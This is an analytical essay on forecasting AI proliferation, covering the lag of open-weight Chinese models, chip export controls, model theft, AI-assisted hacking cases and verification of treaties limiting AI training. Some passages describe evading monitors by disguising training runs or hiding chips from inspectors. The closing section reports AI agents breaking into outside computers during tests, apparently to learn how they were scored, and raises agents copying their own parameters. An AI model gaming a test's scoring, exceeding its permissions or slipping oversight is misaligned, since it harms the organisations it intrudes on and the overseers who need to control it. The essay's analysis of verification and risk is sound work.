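Public benchmarks can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Z.ai claimed that its model GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7 but not as good as Opus 4.8. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. It also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

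Some tests are also too easy to show a difference. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, they scored 21% and 57%. Averaging the two tests would understate the gap in exploit writing, which matters most to a bank's security staff. Epoch adds that the leading companies don't always release their best models, so the most capable models may be further ahead than public ones show.

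Other evidence suggests that the danger could arrive sooner than the benchmarks imply. Developers of closed models can monitor customers, block requests and ban accounts. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and users can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In the joint test, Kimi K3's existing safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model that never refuses than from a stronger closed model whose developer can detect and block him.

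A model can also be good enough for an attacker without being the best. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success, though one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts are cheap: AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. But the simulation has no defenders, and in a real network the first failed attempt could alert them to the rest.

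Evidence from real software is more worrying. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, a model six or seven months behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Testers may also discover a dangerous ability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that testing yields a lower bound, since a model can always do at least what testers have seen it do. In the simplest version of their theory, tests have the same sensitivity *r* at every level of danger. If a model is *d* units past a threshold, the chance that testers have noticed is:

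1 − exp(−*r* × *d*)

When a model crosses the threshold, *d* is zero and so is the chance that anyone has noticed. With *r* set to 1, that chance rises to 63% one unit past the threshold and 86% two units past it. Suppose closed models advance one unit every four months and open-weight models trail them by four months. There is then a 37% chance that an open-weight model crosses the threshold before anyone notices that a closed model has. These numbers are invented, but slow detection reduces warning time here just as it does when inspectors look for a secret enrichment plant.

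### China and the chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, said that Chinese developers were possibly two years behind the American leaders. The next month Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years, which he called an eternity in his field. By the end of 2024 he said that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

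DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first such model, although R1 did not fully catch up. On Epoch's index, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores 142.8, so the lag was five or six months.

The estimates of spring 2024 were more reasonable than this suggests. Open-weight models had taken over a year to match GPT-4, and no Chinese model had clearly done so by then. The mistake was to assume the gap would last. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which people pay to use American models. In early 2025, a Chinese model could match an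 American one on benchmarks and still be further behind in practical use.

In 2026 the lag was still about half a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, has an Epoch score of 151.6, which American models had passed five months earlier. GLM-5.2 was six months behind by CAISI's measure. The leading Chinese developer has changed repeatedly, so an analyst who watched only DeepSeek in 2025 would have missed the rise of Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and by the following June Z.ai had the best open-weight model in the world.

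Z.ai is an awkward case for supporters of the controls because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, 17 months before GLM-5.2 came out, and its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Critics see such results as proof that the controls failed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, which was losing sales because of the controls, said in May 2025 that they had failed. Critics also argue that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient and to develop their own chips.

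Supporters of export controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules and legal to sell to China until late 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence about the loophole in those rules than about the tighter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch's estimates of training compute support him. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, took less than half the compute of the original GPT-4, which is three years older, and about a seventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, and estimates of how many months its models lag behind don't measure that.

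The two sides disagree partly because they expect different results from successful controls. Suppose the rules double what a Chinese developer pays for compute. If the cost of matching a model falls threefold each year, the delay is ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about 7.6 months. If the cost falls sixfold, the delay is 4.6 months, and if it falls sixteenfold, three months. Even effective controls would then delay the developer by only months, so a lag of about six months doesn't prove that they failed. It doesn't prove that they worked either, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have the same problem.

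China also kept getting chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. That day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and a rule in January 2026 set out the terms. Nvidia had already been selling China the weaker H20, except for a few months in 2025 when the US government stopped it. The Chinese government has also discouraged some purchases.

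These leaks and reversals make it hard to measure the controls' effect. If the gap narrows, critics may say the controls failed, while supporters may say Washington relaxed them. A useful forecast would first state how many chips China will obtain, legally and illegally, and then predict what Chinese companies will build.

### Copying and stealing

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can be much cheaper than working out the answers independently. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

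Both accusers compete with the companies they accused and have not published enough for outsiders to check every claim. DeepSeek has said that it did not set out to copy OpenAI and that its training data came from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. That many exchanges could help teach a model particular skills but are unlikely to explain most of what it can do.

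A distilled model should learn best what the original model shows it most often. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so poorly at the hardest hacking tasks. In the joint test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Closed models normally refuse such requests, so a distilled model would have few examples to learn from. But even without distillation, a model could do this poorly because its developer had less compute or less interest in hacking.

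If followers depend heavily on distillation, they will stay behind the leaders, and leaders could lengthen the lag by policing the accounts that use their models. Theft could remove the lag in a day. Nuclear thieves still had to build something, as Pakistan did with A. Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge plans, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters can run it as soon as they have enough chips.

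There seems to be no confirmed public case of a government stealing a leading closed model, but there have been smaller breaches. In March 2023 the parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023, so anyone counting known thefts at the time would have missed his. Forecasters can judge how well a company protects its models, but they may not learn of a theft until long after it happens.

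### Who has been caught

The people caught using AI for hacking have mostly rented it. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, with Iranians the heaviest users. They mainly wanted help with research, translation and ordinary programming. Later cases were more serious:

| Reported | By | Who and what | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
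| July 2025 | Ukraine's computer emergency team | Malware that asked a model for commands; the team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military group APT28 | Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, through a public hosting service |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | A criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms | Claude |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few | Claude |
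| February 2026 | Amazon | Russian-speaking criminals who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries | Commercial AI services |

Anthropic said that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the Chinese operation, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Outside security researchers complained that the company published too little technical evidence for them to check this claim. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or claimed that public information was secret.

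A country's lag in AI can mislead forecasters about what its hackers can do. China's best models trailed America's by months, but this did not hold back the Chinese hackers, because they used an American model. Amazon judged that the criminals who attacked the firewalls had limited skills and gave up on well-defended targets. A list of dangerous actors ranked by chips and research budgets would have included the Chinese state but not these criminals.

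American companies watch the customers who use their closed models and publish some of what they find, but nobody can watch a model on a private computer in the same way. Reported cases are therefore poor evidence that most attackers prefer closed American models. Suppose 100 groups use AI for hacking, 40 with closed models and 60 with open-weight ones. If investigators catch half of the first 40 and 5% of the other 60, they will report 23 cases, and 87% of them will involve closed models.

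The counts by country have similar problems. Google can report only on people who use Gemini, and it doesn't offer Gemini in China, so a Chinese group that prefers a domestic model will be missing from its figures. Careless attackers are easier to catch than careful ones. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a rise in reports may mean they have hired more investigators. None of the reports in the table gives the number of attackers who went undetected.

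Investigations that start from the victims avoid some of this bias, because they can find any model that left a trace. The Ukrainian team found Qwen this way because it had the malware, which contained the requests to the model. If the hackers had instead used Qwen on their own computer to write the malware beforehand, the investigators might never have known a model was involved.

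## What rules and agreements on powerful AI need to predict

Each kind of rule on powerful AI depends on a different forecast. A compute threshold, for example, imposes duties or a ban on any model whose training takes more than a set number of computing operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵. Such a rule depends on the forecast that nobody will be able to build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

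Specialists disagree widely about how much compute AI training should be allowed to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement on AI, four of which would make training above a set amount of compute illegal. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest figure. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, that gap equals about six years of progress, and if it falls sixfold, about four. At those rates, a threshold that is right today would be ten times too high in 15 to 25 months, so a government that adopts one also has to forecast how fast to lower it.

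Governments that impose export controls assume that rivals will be slow to find substitutes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) lists the assumptions behind American policy, including that chip controls will hold back China's own chip production and confine Chinese AI companies to their home market. Both could be scored if Washington, before tightening a rule, published the number of advanced chips it expects Chinese factories to make. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. That may be right, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls even if the claim were wrong.

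A pause or treaty requires forecasts of who might break it, how soon they would gain from doing so, and whether anyone would notice in time. The threat may also come from a country that never signed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers one that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned site with a gigawatt of power will take 12 months. If the limit were lower, training a model at that limit would require a smaller site, which the outsider could probably build sooner. If the treaty has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse can spend its last months preparing.

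### Breakout time for AI

Breakout time for a nuclear weapon depends on a state's stock of uranium and the machines it has to enrich it. The closest equivalent for AI is the time a hidden stock of chips would need to finish a training run of a stated size:

training time = operations needed / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Researchers usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed, which is a rough assumption, the formula gives these times:

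| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1.5 million | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

The last row comes from work on Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group estimated that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader puts the median estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the post's author notes that this figure does not account for later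 detection.

According to the table, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 19 days. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports that the owner of a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Both estimates can be right because they refer to different milestones, as the estimates for Iran did. One training run produces one model, which may be no better than those already on sale. To dominate its rivals, the hidden project would have to do years of research with about a sixty-fifth of their compute.

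The estimate of a decade depends on how much the hidden project would benefit from better methods. In the same discussion, the author said that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects, so the plan lets compute grow and tightly limits progress in algorithms. A reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms everyone else had agreed not to use. Limiting progress in algorithms is a reasonable way to slow a leak, but it would not prevent rediscovery.

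### Would anyone find a hidden data centre?

Smaller data centres are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

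The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of satellite images, in which a computer program missed only four data centres, all below 10 megawatts. Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with deliberate concealment, even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest watching power grids, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. They add that some aircraft carriers have reactors of that size, so a government might power a secret site without using the grid.

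How soon other countries would find such a site depends largely on what their intelligence agencies can do, and little of that is public. A hypothetical example can show which assumptions matter. Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, takes four months to build the site and then needs to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Construction and the run together take 13.5 months. If other countries have a 5% chance of finding the site each month, they have a 50% chance of finding it before the run ends.

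| Assumption changed | Length of project | Chance of discovery before the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 months | 50% |
| Construction takes 12 months | 21.5 months | 67% |
| Monthly chance of discovery is 10% | 13.5 months | 76% |
| Monthly chance of discovery is 2.5% | 13.5 months | 29% |
| Run needs 10²⁶ operations | 5 months | 22% |
| Run needs 10²⁸ operations | 8.2 years | 99% |

The size of the run matters most, because experts disagree about it by factors of ten or more, while the other assumptions vary by factors of two or three. It also changes over time. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a run that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁶ in about 15 months, and the chance of discovery will drop from 50% to 22% even if the inspectors are just as good.

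### Cheating at sites that inspectors know about

A government could also cheat inside a data centre it has declared, for example by training a model while claiming to serve customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that the best disguise tested evaded an external power meter in about one run in seven after a day, and needed 93% more compute to get the same result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposes in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that inspectors also recompute a random sample of the site's recorded work.

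Random checks favour the inspector, because a cheat has to avoid every one of them. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which sets out the same proposal, points out that a failed check doesn't reveal its cause, which may be a harmless fault such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. If such faults spoil one check in a million and inspectors run ten million checks a month, honest sites will produce about ten mismatches a month. Treating each one as a violation would wreck the agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. Inspectors would need to know the normal fault rate before the agreement started.

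They would also need time to install the equipment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that simpler measures, such as erasing a data centre's memory every few minutes, might take around a year to put in place. The paper's guess is that developers would then need at least another year to find ways to train under those limits, unless AI sped up their research. That would give governments about two years to develop something better.

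### How long a pause could last

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time the other side would have. In the model, one country leads and another follows six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

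If both countries pause, each still keeps adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more compute. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. To deter cheating, the other side then has to monitor more closely, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens in month 19 of the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

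The agreement could last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. A promise by both sides to do the same amount of verified safety research extends the limit only to month 25 or 26. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and nothing else changed, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement would fail on its first day.

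These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the values that countries place on winning and on avoiding disaster, but the mechanism is more convincing. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any version of the example allows. The researcher Tom Davidson has similarly criticized the plan for piling up "dry tinder", meaning computers that a government could quickly turn to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the number of chips would reduce that risk, but it would give up much of the economic growth that makes the plan attractive.

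For some dangers, even prompt detection would be too late. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if a breach could give a country a decisive advantage before others responded, inspection alone would be unstable and chips that block forbidden work would be safer. They also note that this case is extreme, because if inspectors could see violations almost at once, the cheating country might have only hours to win. Countries that can restart their own programmes quickly also have less to fear from a rival that breaks the agreement first.

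### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips.

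The means to attack data centres seem to exist. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that drone strikes on 1 March damaged three Amazon Web Services sites.

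A single attack might not delay a country for long, though. If the country's stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it will receive as many chips over the next six months as it has now. So even if a strike destroyed every chip, the country could be back to its present stock in six months, provided that deliveries continued and it had somewhere to put them. A rival that wanted a delay of years would have to keep attacking or hit the chip factories too. For that reason, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models single and repeated strikes separately, with and without attacks on the supply chain.

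The proposal also requires each state to judge how close its rivals are to dominance. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that states could do this. DeepSeek's progress surprised Washington in 2025, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had in 1957. The first Soviet nuclear test was easier to detect because it released radioactive particles, which American and British aircraft collected within weeks, whereas training a model releases nothing comparable.

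Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to fill much of this gap. Intelligence agencies would learn about a rival's project first, and sabotage would start with covert methods well short of bombing. They also describe AI systems taking over AI research and improving themselves with little human involvement, a more specific danger sign than "superintelligence". To reduce the risk of a wider war, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities.

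This reply is stronger on access than on timing. A spy inside a company might well learn that the company had automated most of its research, but even its managers might not know whether dominance was six months or six years away. Military effects are even harder to judge. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, which could expose the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. An adversary watching general measures of AI ability could miss a breakthrough like that.

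Few projects will be close to dominance at any time, so even good spies could raise mostly false alarms, as with nuclear programmes. An alarm that is probably false could justify more spying, and perhaps a reversible cyberattack, but it is a poor reason to bomb another nuclear power's data centres.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. Companies have good reasons to improve their security, since AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes foreign hacking organisations with more than 1,000 staff. But the same measures would keep out the spies who are supposed to make deterrence stable. The forecast that states may sabotage a threatening AI project is plausible, but there is little support for the claim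 that they will do it at the right moment.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear weapons | Powerful AI | Effect on forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Inspectors can count both |
| Copying | Every weapon needs its own material | A thief needs only the parameters and enough chips to run them | One theft can create a new actor overnight |
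| Who leads | Governments | Private companies | Officials may not know what their own country has |
| Threshold | A test, or roughly enough material for one weapon | None agreed | Forecasts are hard to score, and red lines hard to draw |
| Speed | Usually years from decision to weapon | Months between generations of models | An estimate soon goes out of date |
| Past cases | Ten acquisitions | No agreed case | There is no base rate |

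Nuclear inspection also shows how cheating might work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists ways to hide chips at a data centre that inspectors already visit. The owner could put them among the declared chips, keep them in a secret room, or move them during the inspection. Baker suggests making sites hold each delivery for a minimum period, so that the owner can't claim to have just shipped out the chips that inspectors want to see.

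Early nuclear safeguards missed undeclared sites, but Baker finds that those programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This is less reassuring for AI, because a secret uranium plant needed years to make enough material, which left years to detect it, while a secret training run may need only months. A record of chips could also go out of date faster than the record of Iran's uranium did after inspectors lost access, because chips moved by lorry are useful as soon as somebody plugs them in.

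In one respect, AI may be easier to track than its critics allow, because advanced chips come from a much narrower supply chain than enriched uranium. Uranium ore is found in many countries, and several states have secretly built enrichment plants. For advanced chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print them, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today.

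Chips also leave sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more optimistic. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large sites that governments could declare. Knowing where a chip is is more useful than knowing who owns it, but Epoch AI had confirmed the locations of data centres holding only 15% of the total. It had looked only for large, visible ones.

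Enforcing low limits on the size of chip clusters depends almost entirely on tracking the chips. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 600 times that size, so inspectors would have to follow the chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also want information from companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment, because a secret site would need that equipment as well as chips.

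A treaty meant to prevent one country from dominating can tolerate a small hidden stock of chips for longer than a treaty meant to stop anyone from building, say, a model that helps to design a pathogen. If the world's compute doubles every six months, a hidden stock that starts at 1.5% of the total and doesn't grow will be less than 0.4% after a year, making it a weaker basis for overtaking everyone else. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold in that year, the same chips can do what took three times as many before.

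The case for tracking is good for the next few years and for large projects. It weakens as training methods improve, as China makes more of its own chips, and as developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites or ordinary gaming chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out.

### What current policy would tell forecasters

No agreement limits frontier AI today, and the AI Futures Project gives a deal like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They planned another exchange by November. Forecasters could learn from incident reports how often systems fail, and the talks may show what each government fears, but neither would reveal how many chips a country has. If either side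 offered a list of its largest data centres, that would be much better evidence that it wanted limits, because disclosing the list would be a sacrifice and the other side could check it.

Companies have made promises too. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. A promise to "pace" progress is too vague to use in a forecast, because nobody can tell whether a company has kept it until the company names a rate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that a paced form of automated AI research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

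The evaluators would probably help forecasters most. They could test models before release and see how much compute goes into research, which would show how far the best private models are ahead of the public ones. But outsiders would learn only what the evaluators could publish. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for more disclosure so that independent experts can project trends, and notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's training in detail in 2020. Six American technology companies accepted outside auditors in a White House accord on 29 September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no Chinese developer signed it, so forecasters would learn little from it about the companies most likely to catch up.

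### Are AI agents actors too?

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' computers several times during tests, without permission. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the largest case and reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. The agents weren't pursuing a dangerous capability in the way states and terrorist groups do, and they still depended on their developer's chips. For now, a forecaster should list the developer as the actor and raise the estimated chance that it causes harm unintentionally. An agent would need to be listed separately if it could copy its parameters and keep running on computers its developer didn't control. The warning signs would be unexplained use of chips and large transfers of data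 out of a company, which security staff are better placed to notice than analysts who study intentions.
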